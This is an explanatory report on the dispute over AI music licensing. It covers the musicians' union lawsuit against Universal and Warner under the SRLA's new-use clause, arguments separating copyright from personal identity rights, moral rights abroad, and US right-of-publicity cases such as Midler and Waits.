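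The payment depends heavily on the licence's price. If the licence brought in $1 billion, with everything else unchanged, each player would get $12.50 a recording and the guitarist would get $6,250. Houghton thinks the major labels could each earn billions of dollars from AI deals and settlements, though he gives no calculation. The musicians' percentage matters less than the union's rhetoric implies. Even if musicians received all of the $10 million, each would get only $1.25 a recording. The union therefore needs to know what the labels charge, but the labels have kept those prices confidential.

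Payments of 12.5 cents would cost more to send than they are worth, so a pooled fund is more likely. The singers' contract already uses one. According to SAG-AFTRA, a label that releases a track with a purely synthetic voice must pay a distribution fund the streaming royalties it would have owed for a human singer. That term covers the label's releases and does not set a price for training.

Who benefits from a pool depends on how it divides the money. The AFM's existing Special Payments Fund pays musicians according to their union recording wages over the past several years. If AI money were distributed on the same terms, a busy session player today would get a share for recordings he didn't play on, while a guitarist who made his last record in 1985 would get nothing for the solos the developer used. A pool could instead pay according to how often people stream each original recording,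 which would favour players on hits. Paying musicians according to how much their recordings influenced the output would come closest to the campaign's slogan, but it would depend on the attribution methods described above.

### What the labels say

The labels have argued publicly that AI companies should pay for music, and they presented their 2025 licences with Suno and Udio as new income for artists and songwriters. They have also said that artists may choose whether an AI service uses their names and voices. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a coalition of artists' organisations wanted the future of music "built with artists, songwriters and their representatives". In reply, the labels' international trade body, the IFPI, described music companies as "leading the fight" to protect artists and songwriters, according to AXS TV.

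The labels say they will share AI revenue with "artists", but they can do so without paying session musicians. A featured artist's royalty contract normally gives the artist part of what the label earns from licences, although the label may first deduct any advance it has not yet recouped. Session musicians have no such contract.

For this reason, Houghton's (2026) claim in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the labels keep all the proceeds is too broad. He also reports that the union accuses the labels of hypocrisy for telling courts in 2024 that AI harmed human creators, then maintaining that they owed those creators nothing once they had licences to sell. The accusation is effective publicity, but it does not show that the labels owe musicians money, because an owner can consistently demand payment from a developer while denying that it owes its former employees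 a share.

A different remark by the labels may be more useful to the union. When Universal and Warner asked a judge to dismiss the AFM's lawsuit over the existing contract, they argued that AI pay is a matter for collective bargaining, and both companies are now in those negotiations. The film studios declined to discuss a share of AI revenue with the directors, but these two labels would find it awkward to do the same after what they told the court.

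### The musicians outside the contract

Independent musicians had objected to the union's approach before the talks began. In a December 2025 petition in *We Need a Union*, Ray claims that only "several thousand" musicians record regularly for major labels under AFM contracts. Ray also accuses the union of failing to prepare for a strike in its last film and television negotiations, and of using non-disclosure agreements to hide the weak result. Relix names the drummer Joe Russo, the keyboard player John Medeski and the guitarist Marc Ribot among the petition's supporters.

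The petitioners asked the AFM to refuse any AI training licence for major-label recordings without the musicians' consent. They also wanted the majors to fund health insurance and other portable benefits for people who play on the independent records they distribute. They asked for the new contract to end on 30 April 2028 so that the AFM could join a possible general strike the next day. If the union would not represent independent musicians, they wanted it to give up its exclusive claim to them. The union's rules allow it to fine, expel or blacklist members who join a rival.

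The AFM has since adopted the first demand in substance, but it appears not to have answered the others publicly. It came closest in its notice for the March rally, where it said that the concerns of every working musician, "from independent creators to those working in major studios", were driving its strategy. Some of the critics attended the rally. Elsila lists Ribot and members of the Music Workers Alliance, which had circulated the petition, among those present in Times Square.

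The benefits demand is hard to meet through this contract, because a major label that only distributes a record did not hire the musicians who played on it. Independent musicians would also struggle to bargain for themselves. An article from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy traces the weakness of musicians' organising to a 1984 federal labour board ruling. People who count as self-employed cannot compel a company to negotiate, and they risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on prices together.

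Their recordings are still going to AI companies. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, has signed licences with Udio and ElevenLabs, according to AXS TV. The musicians on those recordings have no collective contract that might entitle them to a share, and a deal between the AFM and the four companies it is bargaining with would not give them such a contract.

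## Whether AI licensing is a new use under the musicians' contract

Session musicians who recorded under the AFM's contract may already have a right to payment when a label licenses their work to an AI company. The union is suing Universal and Warner in a New York federal court to establish that right. Its claim relies on Article 21 of the contract, the SRLA, which sets out what a label owes when it uses a recording for a purpose the agreement does not cover.

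### From copyright suits to licences

On 24 June 2024, Universal, Warner, Sony and other record companies sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, accusing them of copying recordings to train their models. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) repeats one of the labels' examples, in which a prompt for energetic 1950s rock and roll over a twelve-bar blues produced 29 tracks that, the labels said, evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

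The labels told the courts that performers would suffer too. They accused the developers of "replacing the work of human artists" and diluting the royalties those artists share. They also warned that AI-generated music could overrun the market for recordings made by people.

Two of the three major labels settled with AI music developers in late 2025. Universal made a deal with Udio in October. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November in an agreement covering both its recordings and its music publishing, as Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reported. Days later, Warner settled with Suno, which acquired Warner's concert service Songkick in the deal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The companies announced that the developers would build new services on licensed music.

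Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio, and Universal is still suing Suno. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported in April that a judge had let Sony pursue its claim that Udio evaded YouTube's barriers against downloading. Both disputes have also grown as the labels learned what was in the training data. Universal and Sony first sued Suno over 560 recordings and later asked to add another 61,026. Sony sought to add more than 30,000 to its Udio case, according to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony’s Bid*. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed a second New York suit, evidently against Udio, after the court refused to let it expand the first. Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno in September 2026.

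Universal is therefore licensing recordings to one developer while suing another for using them without a licence. The union's contract claim concerns only the licences, so it does not depend on whether the developers had a fair-use defence.

### The union's suit

The AFM sued on 5 June 2026. Federal labour law lets a union sue an employer for breaking a collective agreement. Many such agreements require arbitration instead, but the SRLA has no arbitration procedure.

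The American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* originally named Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group Corp. In a letter to Judge Edgardo Ramos on 10 July, Warner Music Group (2026) replied that it was the wrong defendant because it is a holding company that never signed the SRLA, owns no copyrights itself and has no licence with Suno or Udio. The Warner companies that signed are its record labels. At a conference on 21 July the judge allowed the union to amend its complaint, and three days later the union replaced the parent company with Warner Records and Atlantic Recording Corp., leaving the substance of the claim unchanged.

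In its amended complaint (case 1:26-cv-04760), the union alleges that the labels broke Article 21 by paying session musicians nothing for the licences and by withholding the information the article requires. The union says it still does not know which recordings the labels licensed, who performed on them, when they came out or when the developers received them.

The union wants the court to declare that the labels broke the contract on both counts. It has asked for a jury and seeks damages, in an amount to be set at trial, plus interest and legal fees. It has not asked the court to stop the licences or order the developers to delete their models.

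### How labels have paid for earlier new uses

Article 21(a) applies to recordings made under the union's agreements since January 1954, so it covers a guitarist who played on an album in 1975. If a label uses such a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement", it must pay the musicians who worked on it what they would have earned under another union contract, "the AFM agreement that would then be effective", had they made the recording for the new purpose.

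When a label licenses an old album track for a commercial, for example, the players should receive what the AFM's separate contract for commercials would pay them for a new session, even though they don't record again. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026) explains this using an example from the union's website. Placing a track in a film works in much the same way, using the rates for film sessions.

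This method suits a large fee for one song. It suits small licences badly, because paying every player a session wage could cost more than the licence brings in. The union and the labels have therefore agreed special rates for some uses. The 2017 text of the SRLA, which Warner cites in its letter, includes these:

| Use of the recording | New-use payment |
|---|---|
| Video game, flat licence fee below $30,000 | 3% of the fee, split between the pension fund and a trust fund for live music |
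| Video game, flat licence fee of $30,000 or more | $198 to each session musician, plus extras and a pension contribution |
| Film or television in the US or Canada, licence fee of $7,500 or less | 7% of the label's licence revenue or $165, whichever is greater, plus a pension contribution |
| Certain consumer products and online video | 3% of the label's licence revenue |
| Commercial made and shown only abroad | 4% of the label's licence revenue, between $150 and $3,500 |

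Several of these payments go into shared funds, partly to avoid tracing each player. A 3 per cent rate would also be modest if the parties adopted it for AI. On the hypothetical $10 million licence for one million recordings, it would yield $300,000, or 30 cents a recording.

The special rates came out of disputes like the present one. Warner's lawyer told Judge Ramos that the parties had disagreed over whether any AFM agreement applied to video games and foreign licences, and had then settled the matter in bargaining. The SRLA's side letters show that the union in return waived its claims over past licences, in October 2011 for video games, consumer products and new media, and in April 2017 for a longer list that included mobile apps and foreign uses.

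The labels can use this history to argue that bargaining is the normal way to set rates for a new technology. But they also wanted protection from new-use claims that arose before the special rates existed, which suggests that they took those claims seriously. The AI dispute could end the same way, with a rate in the next SRLA and a waiver covering the 2025 licences. The musicians might then earn something from future deals but little or nothing from the ones that prompted the lawsuit.

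### The union's reasoning and the labels' defences

The union first claims that the SRLA covers thousands of the licensed recordings. It cannot name them, so it pleads this "on information and belief", meaning it believes the allegation but does not yet have proof. Warner objects that adding this phrase does not make a bare assertion sufficient. The objection is weak on this point because the labels have the lists and are refusing to hand them over. Universal and Warner have also hired union musicians for decades, so it would be surprising if a large part of either catalogue contained none of them.

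The union argues that training an AI model is a purpose the SRLA doesn't cover, and the labels agree. Warner points out that the parties signed the current agreement in March 2023, before Suno and Udio existed, and it quotes, as an admission, the union's statement that the contract does not cover AI. Warner concludes that no payment is due, while the union says this gap is why Article 21 applies.

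Under the special rates, licensing a track to a game company or an app counts as a new use by the label. That makes it difficult for a label to argue that the AI developer, not the label, "uses" the recording.

The main disagreement is over the union's conclusion that musicians must be paid. In its letter to the court, Universal called Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". On this reading, a label uses the clause only to determine which other AFM contract to consult. No AFM contract sets pay for AI training, so there is no rate to convert. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* reported that the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded at the July conference that no such rate or contract exists.

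The union replied in July that the clause applies to every new use, including those without an established rate. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) reports the union's account that a 1999 bargain let labels reuse recordings for purposes nobody had yet thought of, provided they paid the musicians. If the duty applied only where a rate already existed, labels would owe nothing for uses too new to have one. The union also argued that people may stream the generated songs or put them in videos, and that AFM contracts already set rates for those uses.

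The labels have the stronger argument about the formula. Article 21(a) sets the payment by reference to another agreement, and the union admits that no such agreement exists. The point about streaming doesn't solve this, because a rate for playing a guitarist's recording doesn't obviously apply to playing a new song by a model trained on that recording. But the clause also provides that the label "shall pay", and the union can argue that this duty applies even without a set price. Courts sometimes supply a reasonable price when the parties clearly intended payment, but they are less willing to do so when the parties chose a formula that produces no figure.

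The union might be able to supply the missing agreement itself. Article 21(a) does not require the labels to have signed the other AFM contract, and the film rates come from a contract with film producers. If the AFM agreed terms with an AI developer for sessions recorded specifically for AI training, it could argue that those terms set the price for later licences. The labels would no doubt object to a rate they had no part in negotiating, and the agreement would come too late for licences signed in 2025.

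Warner next argues that pay for AI should be settled in bargaining. It accuses the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales" and cites cases in which courts refused to write contract terms for the parties. The union answers that it is enforcing a term the parties have already written, and that negotiating a new contract does not suspend the old one. Most of the dispute therefore depends on what Article 21(a) means. If it already requires payment, the court would be enforcing the contract, although it would still have to decide the amount.

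Judge Ramos questioned both sides at the conference. He said the labels were presumably profiting from the licences and asked why they shouldn't pay the musicians, whom he called the music's "authors", although in law the author is the label. He also compared AI to sampling in rap, which he said unions, artists and labels had eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why AI was different. Universal's lawyer, Orin Snyder, agreed when Ramos summed up the company's position as a duty to meet the musicians and work out their share.

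That concession may help the musicians less than it seems to, because the labels could bargain in good faith and still refuse to pay them for the licences they have already signed with AI companies.

Warner also argues that the musicians have suffered no injury. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* quotes the company as saying that "no contract entitles AFM members to any portion of AI licensing revenues". This adds little to the argument about rates, because the musicians have lost money if Article 21 requires payment, and their claim fails anyway if it doesn't.

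Warner has a stronger case for keeping any compensation for past infringement than for keeping the licence fees. The union believes the settlements included both, and it wants a share of each. Warner replies that no AFM contract gives musicians part of a legal settlement. The labels had not put the recordings to any use when Suno and Udio copied them without permission, so it is harder to call compensation for that copying a new-use payment. The union's best answer is that the settlements also licensed the earlier training retroactively, but it would need to see the agreements to prove this.

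### The September reply

On 4 September the union filed its opposition to the motions to dismiss. Its central argument, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, is that Article 21(a) is "reasonably susceptible to more than one interpretation". A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, and will normally let a contract claim continue if the wording is ambiguous and the plaintiff's reading is plausible, whether or not it is the best one. The parties can then produce evidence of what they meant, such as notes from earlier negotiations.

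The union also proposed a rate. It argued that the SRLA's sampling provisions cover part of what the labels licensed, because they apply when someone encodes part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. The provisions fit AI training poorly, since a developer normally copies the whole recording and the finished model does not play it back. Applying a sampling fee to a bulk licence would also produce absurd sums.

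The comparison with sampling works better for Starstruck, the licensed service that Udio is reported to be planning. Users would choose an artist and a recording to work from, in modes called Cover, Reimagine, Remix and Create. The sampling rate might apply to a remix that contains part of the original track, but it would be harder to apply to a song that only imitates the track's style. The union could therefore win payment for some of the service's output but none for training.

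### The claim about notice

The union has a stronger case that labels had to notify it of AI licensing than that they had to pay for it. Under Article 21(a), a label "must first provide" the union with the identity of the records and their intended use before carrying out a new use. A standard form, Exhibit F, has fields for titles, artists, release dates and the licensee's details. It also has boxes for films, commercials and "Other", with space to describe the medium, where a label could have written "AI training" without knowing what it owed.

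Warner argues that the duty to give notice arises only when another AFM agreement supplies a rate. Otherwise, it says, labels would have to report every licence they grant, which would be absurd. The union replies that notice is a separate duty, and that under the labels' reading a company could avoid that duty by never giving notice.

The contract weakens Warner's warning about absurd results. Article 24(b) of the 2017 text requires a label to notify the union within 60 days of "each sale, assignment, lease, license or other transfer of title" of a recording made under the agreement. The label must identify the recordings, their intended use and the licensee. So the parties seem to have already accepted very broad reporting, whether or not a licence leads to a new-use payment.

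The union's amended complaint relies on Article 21 and Exhibit F and does not cite Article 24. The labels could answer that a training licence transfers no title, or that the article excuses an inadvertent failure if the label corrects it promptly. They would have trouble calling the failure inadvertent now that the union has sued them over it.

Notice would be useful to the union even without an immediate payment. The form does not ask for the names of session players, but the union could match the titles against its own session records. It could then tell the labels how many of its members' recordings were in the deals, which would help it set a price in the SRLA talks.

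### What a ruling could change

Briefing on the motions was due to end on 11 September 2026, and Judge Ramos does not appear to have ruled since. He has paused discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence, and encouraged the parties to keep bargaining.

Houghton writes that a dismissal would force musicians to renegotiate AI protections from scratch, which slightly overstates the setback because Warner's lawyer said the two sides had already exchanged proposals on AI pay. The union would still lose a source of pressure, and the labels would have less reason to pay for past licences. If the judge lets the case continue, discovery could force Universal and Warner to disclose the licences and the list of recordings. The labels may fear this more than the damages, because other artists and developers would also like to know the terms. That gives the labels a reason to settle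 before they have to produce the documents.

The judge could also dismiss the demand for payment and keep the demand for notice. This would be a reasonable result given the contract's wording, though the union's argument that the contract is ambiguous may well be enough to prevent the dismissal of either demand for now.

Even a complete victory would give musicians only payment and notice. Article 26 gives the label the right to exploit recordings as it sees fit in "any and all media, whether now known or hereafter invented". A label that notified the union and paid what it owed could license the guitarist's solos for training over his objection. To get the right of refusal that the union's campaign demands, musicians will have to win it in the new contract.

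Article 21 entitles musicians to payment because they played on a recording. A guitarist would receive the same amount whether a generated track carried his name or sounded nothing like him, so the case will not decide who controls a musician's identity. Warner has said that artists will control the use of their names and voices under its Suno deal, but the union is not suing over that promise.

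## The argument that owning a work is not owning the person

Neither the musicians' lawsuit nor Nolan's complaint about the studios depends on a right in anyone's identity. The Trichordist brings one in under the heading "Copyright Is Not Personhood". The editor does not number the steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Copyright in a work and a person's rights in their name, likeness, voice and identity come from different bodies of law.
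2. A company that owns the copyright does not, for that reason alone, own the rights in identity.
3. Generative AI systems use people's identities as well as their works, for example when they accept a musician's name as a prompt.
4. A licence of the work therefore does not authorise the use of the identity, and a licensor who knows that the developer will use a creator's name may be liable.

The editor includes the phrase "by itself" in the second premise, which allows for a contract that transfers both. In October, The Trichordist had already applied this premise to work made for hire, arguing that a label can be the legal author of a recording without acquiring the performer's right of publicity.

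The conclusion needs a further premise. Using someone's name without permission is unlawful only if some law forbids that particular use, so the first three premises could all be true and a developer might still not need permission from the guitarist whose name a user types. The editor partly acknowledges this by imagining a user who asks for something that looks "like a Christopher Nolan movie" and calling it a separate question whether this violates any of Nolan's rights. Holding the licensor liable would require yet another premise, because the developer, not the label, runs the system.

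Nolan's argument is only about copyright. He wants owners to defend their films, and a studio that sued every infringer would meet his demand. The identity argument would still apply if a label licensed its catalogue lawfully, at a good price, and shared the money with its musicians. It also changes who can sue, because a director who cannot sue over a copyright the studio owns can still sue over the misuse of his own name.

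The Trichordist presents the musicians as going further than Nolan by arguing that owning a work is not owning the person. The AFM's slogan against unauthorised replication supports this reading. But the union's demands mostly concern recorded performances, so the identity argument is largely the site's own.

### Federal and state sources

The first premise is broadly correct about US law. Congress created copyright by statute, under a power the Constitution gives it, while state legislatures and judges created the right of publicity. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*, voices and likenesses are not copyrightable, even though copyrightable works can capture them.

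The division is not quite as clean as the commentary suggests. False endorsement, the claim that a use misleads people into thinking a person approved a product, comes from federal trademark law. Publicity rights, like copyright, are positive law, meaning law that people have made, although the editor contrasts copyright as "federal positive law" with the rights of the human person. A court will protect a guitarist's name only as far as a statute or earlier decision allows, however natural his claim to it may seem.

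### An actor and a director without contracts

Film contracts usually settle who owns what, so courts seldom have to decide what a performer or director would own without a contract. Two federal appeals courts had to do so in 2015, six weeks apart.

The first case was the Ninth Circuit's *Garcia v. Google*. Cindy Lee Garcia had earned $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. The film-maker instead used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, and dubbed over her two sentences so that she appeared to ask whether Mohammed was a child molester. He uploaded a trailer to YouTube in 2012. News outlets linked the film to violent protests across the Middle East. An Egyptian cleric called for the killing of everyone involved, and Garcia received death threats.

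She first sued in a California state court, relying on privacy and publicity rights among other claims. When that court refused an urgent order, she dropped the case and went to federal court. There she argued that she owned the copyright in her performance, so Google had to remove the film. Two of three appeal judges thought she was likely to succeed and ordered Google to take it down. A panel of eleven judges then reversed that decision.

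The majority held that the "work" protected by copyright was the film, and that Garcia's performance was an inseparable part of it. The Copyright Office had refused to register the performance for the same reason. The judges feared that separate copyrights for every performer would make films almost impossible to distribute, and noted that the silent *Ben-Hur* had advertised a cast of 125,000. They also held that Garcia had not "fixed" her performance in a lasting form, which the statute requires of an author. The film-maker and his crew had fixed it, and she had never agreed to the result.

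Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting, asked whether Jimi Hendrix had no copyright in recordings of his concerts because he was playing the guitar and not running the recorder. He argued that contracts would solve the practical problem, since almost all film performers sign their rights away or give implied permission. His view would have given performers something to bargain with. The majority's ruling is narrower than its language suggests, because Garcia wanted an order forcing Google to act and so had to show that the law clearly favoured her.

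Copyright was an odd remedy for Garcia because it protects an author's commercial interest in a work, and she feared for her life and reputation. The Ninth Circuit suggested that privacy law or the right of publicity might suit her better, and compared her position with that of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, whose two cases illustrate the first premise well. Hogan tried to use copyright to make the website Gawker take down a sex tape, and a judge refused because the harm was to him personally. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million over the same tape, on claims that included invasion of privacy.

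Garcia had no such success. In *The Other Side of Garcia*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2016) notes that no court had decided Garcia's publicity claim, and believes that copyright law should override it. Copyright and publicity rights can conflict even though they have separate sources.

In the second case, Alex Merkin agreed to direct a short film, *Heads Up*, for $1,500. Everyone else in the cast and crew of about thirty signed a work-for-hire agreement, but Merkin never did, despite several reminders. After the shoot he kept the hard drive of footage, registered a copyright in it and told the producer that the film could not come out without his consent. His threats led a New York film school to cancel a screening.

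The Second Circuit ruled in *16 Casa Duse, LLC v. Alex Merkin & Maurice A. Reichman* (2015) that a director has no separate copyright in his contribution to a film. A song or dance that exists independently can keep its own copyright when a film includes it, but direction cannot be separated from the film.

The judges added that a director may still be the author of a whole film, alone or jointly. Merkin accepted that he was not a joint author, so the court had to decide which side was the "dominant author". He had made many of the creative decisions on set, but the production company had started the project, bought the script, chosen the cast and crew and controlled the schedule. It had also signed all the agreements with other people, a factor the judges thought decisively favoured it.

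That test favors whoever organizes the production. A director who wrote the script, raised the money and hired the crew might pass it, but on a studio film the studio does most of this. Nolan's remark that guild members hardly ever own their films would probably hold for most members even without signed contracts.

Session musicians end up without a copyright for a different reason. The Copyright Act lists sound recordings as a kind of work, and the Congress that wrote it expected the performers and the record producer normally to be the authors. A guitarist who played on a record with no contract would therefore have a much stronger claim than Garcia had. In practice, he signs that claim away or the label counts him as an employee. Since 1994, a separate federal law has let musicians sue people who make or sell bootleg recordings of their concerts, but it does not help with a session the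 guitarist agreed to record.

### Radin's wedding ring

The Trichordist credits the idea of "personhood rights" to Margaret Jane Radin. *Property and Personhood* (Radin, 1982) was about a rather different question, why some possessions matter to their owners far beyond their price.

One of Radin's examples is a wedding ring. If a thief steals it from a jeweller, insurance money makes up for the loss, but perhaps no amount of money would if he stole it from a loving spouse. Radin calls the spouse's ring personal property, because it has become part of how its owner lives and understands herself. The same ring is fungible property when the jeweller holds it, because the jeweller would happily exchange it for anything of equal value.

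For Radin, strong feeling alone does not make property personal, since the law would then only be adding up preferences. A shoe fetishist may be as attached to a shoe as a spouse is to a ring. Radin would deny special status to an attachment if there is a moral consensus that such attachments damage a person's healthy development. She accepts that a consensus can be hard to find, and a sceptic might doubt that it makes the standard as objective as she wants.

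A name or a voice fits Radin's scheme badly. She writes about things outside a person that have become bound up with the self, such as a house, an heirloom or a family album. The right of publicity concerns something that was part of the person from the start and that someone else wants to exploit. Radin comes closest to it when she discusses the body. She writes that blood and hair can become ordinary commodities once they are removed, but may be too personal to count as property while they are still part of a person.

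A model that sings new songs in a singer's voice exploits an ability that the singer still has and may still earn a living from. This makes the voice different from hair sold to a wigmaker, even though a recording also separates the sound from the singer. Rothman draws a similar line in the abstract of a later article, *Postmortem Publicity Rights at the Property-Personality Divide*. She describes the right of publicity as involving property in a person, which goes beyond Radin's property for personhood, and thinks this strengthens Radin's view that such property differs from other kinds.

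Radin's theory could give more support to a claim that the commentary does not make, which is that a musician should have some say over the recording itself. For a label, the master recording of a 1975 session is like the ring in the shop, because any other master that earned the same would do, but for the guitarist who played the solo, it may be more like the ring on a spouse's finger. Giving him a say on that basis would blur the line between the work and the person, on which the first premise relies. Radin writes that there cannot be a bright line between person and thing.

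Radin's later work also does not fit easily with a demand for compensation. She argued in *Market-Inalienability* that people cannot flourish if certain aspects of life can be priced and sold. A right to license one's name gives the name a price. *Unmasking the Right of Publicity* (2020) describes a related criticism, that a property right in personality strips away individual identity. The Trichordist could reply that a right to refuse is worth having even if many people choose to sell.

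Radin therefore gives the commentary useful terms but little support for its first premise, which rests on statutes and cases. Her ideas may be more useful against a company that has bought someone's identity outright. Mundy (2026) draws on theories of personhood and personal property to argue that people who rely on publicity rights to make deepfakes should find it hard to win in court. Gervais and Holmes, in *Fame Property Identity*, trace the right of publicity to a mixture of privacy, personhood and property. This account seems closer to the law than one based on personhood alone, because a right that owners can sell has plainly moved some way towards ordinary property.

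### Moral rights

In much of the world, copyright law protects the person behind a work through moral rights. These let authors insist on being named and object to changes to their work, but only changes that would harm their honour or reputation. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has included moral rights since 1928. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Study on the Moral Rights of Attribution and Integrity* (2017) quotes the convention's current text, under which authors keep these rights "even after the transfer" of their economic rights.

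Directors benefit when the law treats them as authors. EU law counts a film's principal director as one of its authors. French law presumes that the director, the screenwriter and the composer of the original score, among others, are co-authors of the film, and they cannot sign away their moral rights. German authors can license their copyright but cannot sell it during their lifetime. But German law lets film directors object only to gross distortions of their work.

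These rules have helped American film-makers. A company owned the US copyright in John Huston's *The Asphalt Jungle*, and a French television channel planned to show a colourised version. In 1991 France's highest civil court ruled for Huston's heirs and his co-writer, holding that they could invoke French moral rights regardless of who counted as the author under US law. A French court might let Nolan object to a version of *The Odyssey* with a new ending made using AI, even if Universal had approved it.

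Performers gained similar rights later. The 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty lets musicians insist on being named for their live performances and sound recordings, unless the use makes that impractical. That exception might excuse leaving thirty string players out of a credit. The Beijing Treaty of 2012 gave performers in film and television the same right, and took effect in 2020 without the United States. Britain gave performers moral rights in 2006, but a label or producer can ask them to waive those rights in the contract.

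Moral rights would solve only part of the problem the commentary describes, because they attach to a particular work or performance. A generated guitar solo that does not alter an existing recording would not violate a musician's right to object to distortion of his work. A guitarist's right to be named on his own record does not let him stop a stranger from typing his name into a prompt. Moral rights would help more with the AFM's demand for credit, or in a case where a developer had altered a musician's recording.

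### What the United States chose instead

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without writing general moral rights into its copyright law. Congress concluded that existing American law met the treaty's requirements, and the head of the UN agency that administers the treaty agreed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the protections Congress relied on included trademark, contract, defamation, privacy and state right-of-publicity laws, as well as authors' control over adaptations.

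Congress thus counted publicity law as a partial substitute for something other countries put into copyright. The separation in the first premise is real, but partly the result of American policy. Legislators had an alternative in the Film Integrity Act, a 1987 bill prompted by the quarrel over colourising old films. It would have required the consent of a film's principal director and screenwriter for material alterations, but it did not pass.

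The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gave limited moral rights to painters, sculptors and some other visual artists, but it excludes films and works made for hire and does not cover sound recordings. American directors have had to bargain for what French law gives directors automatically, and their guild's contracts contain detailed rules on credits and editing. According to Touron (2025), American musicians rely on a patchwork of protections for artistic integrity, including publicity rights and trademark law.

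The U.S. Supreme Court later weakened the trademark part of that patchwork. After Twentieth Century Fox failed to renew the copyright in a 1949 television series, a company called Dastar edited the series and sold it on video as its own product. Fox argued that Dastar had misstated the origin of the goods. In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003), the Court ruled unanimously that "origin" refers to whoever produced the physical videos, not whoever created the programme on them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the opposite reading would create "a species of mutant copyright law".

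The series in *Dastar* was out of copyright, but some lower courts have applied the ruling to works still under copyright. If a company released an AI remix of a guitarist's recording and left out his name, trademark law would probably not require it to credit him. The ruling is less of an obstacle when a company uses his name to advertise a track he had nothing to do with, because the company is then making a false statement about his involvement in the product.

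The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* (2019) concluded that the American patchwork of moral rights protections was important but had room for improvement. It suggested possible changes to trademark law and the Visual Artists Rights Act, and said Congress might also consider a federal right of publicity. Rothman (2019) observed in *U. S. Copyright Office Considers a Federal Right of Publicity* that this last suggestion came in a report about authors' moral rights, not personality rights in general. If Congress created such a right, copyright and publicity would both have a basis in federal statute, and the commentary's first premise would need to be restated. The second premise could stay the same, because Congress could still give the recording to the label and the name to the guitarist.

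## What the law protects in a name, a likeness and a voice

The commentary's argument works only if some law forbids AI companies from using a musician's identity without permission. In the United States, that law is mainly the right of publicity. To win in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent and gained an advantage from it, and that she suffered an injury, such as a lost fee. The requirements differ slightly in New York, where the defendant must have used a person's name, picture or voice within the state, for advertising or trade, and without written consent, as the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) wrote in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*

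Suppose a shop advertises strings with a violinist's photograph and a prominent line saying she has no connection with the product. She would have a good publicity claim, because the shop used her face to sell strings without asking her. She could hardly sue for defamation or exposure of her private life, since the advertisement contains nothing false and the photograph reveals nothing private. Trademark law would not help much either, because it depends on confusion and the shop has told buyers the truth.

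### A musician who crosses state lines

Most states recognise the right in some form, but they differ on whom it covers. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) notes that some protect only residents, or exclude the dead.

A guitarist who lives in Nashville does not gain California's protection by recording in Los Angeles, because he objects to the company's use of his identity, not to the session. His home state and the place of that use matter more. Some courts apply the law of the person's home state, while others apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. New York requires a use in New York, but Judge Oetken accepted, at an early stage of the case, that online marketing and sales to customers there could meet that requirement.

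A company that sells an AI service nationwide may therefore face claims under many laws at once. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action against Suno in Massachusetts. They rely on the laws of more than a dozen states, according to The Tokyo Ticker's *Your voice is not a genre* (2026).

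Whether a performer's publicity rights survive death can depend on where the performer lived. Marilyn Monroe's executors had maintained that she was a New Yorker, which spared her estate California taxes. When a company that managed her image later claimed California's posthumous publicity right, the Ninth Circuit held it to the executors' position in 2012. New York did not recognize such a right at the time, so the company lost.

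### Two singers, a robot and a human cannonball

Judges in California dealt with voice imitation long before software could do it. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

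In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that an advertiser breaks California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. California's publicity statute covered only a person's actual voice, so the court relied on common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. The case strongly supports the commentary's second premise, because a valid licence for the song gave Ford no right to imitate Midler's voice.

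Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, brought a similar case against Frito-Lay. Its advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate his rasp in a Doritos radio advertisement modelled on his song "Step Right Up". A lawyer warned the agency that it might be sued, but thought a suit would fail because the law doesn't protect a musical style. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both sums in 1992. Waits's own counsel agreed in court that style isn't protected, but the agency lost because it had also copied his voice.

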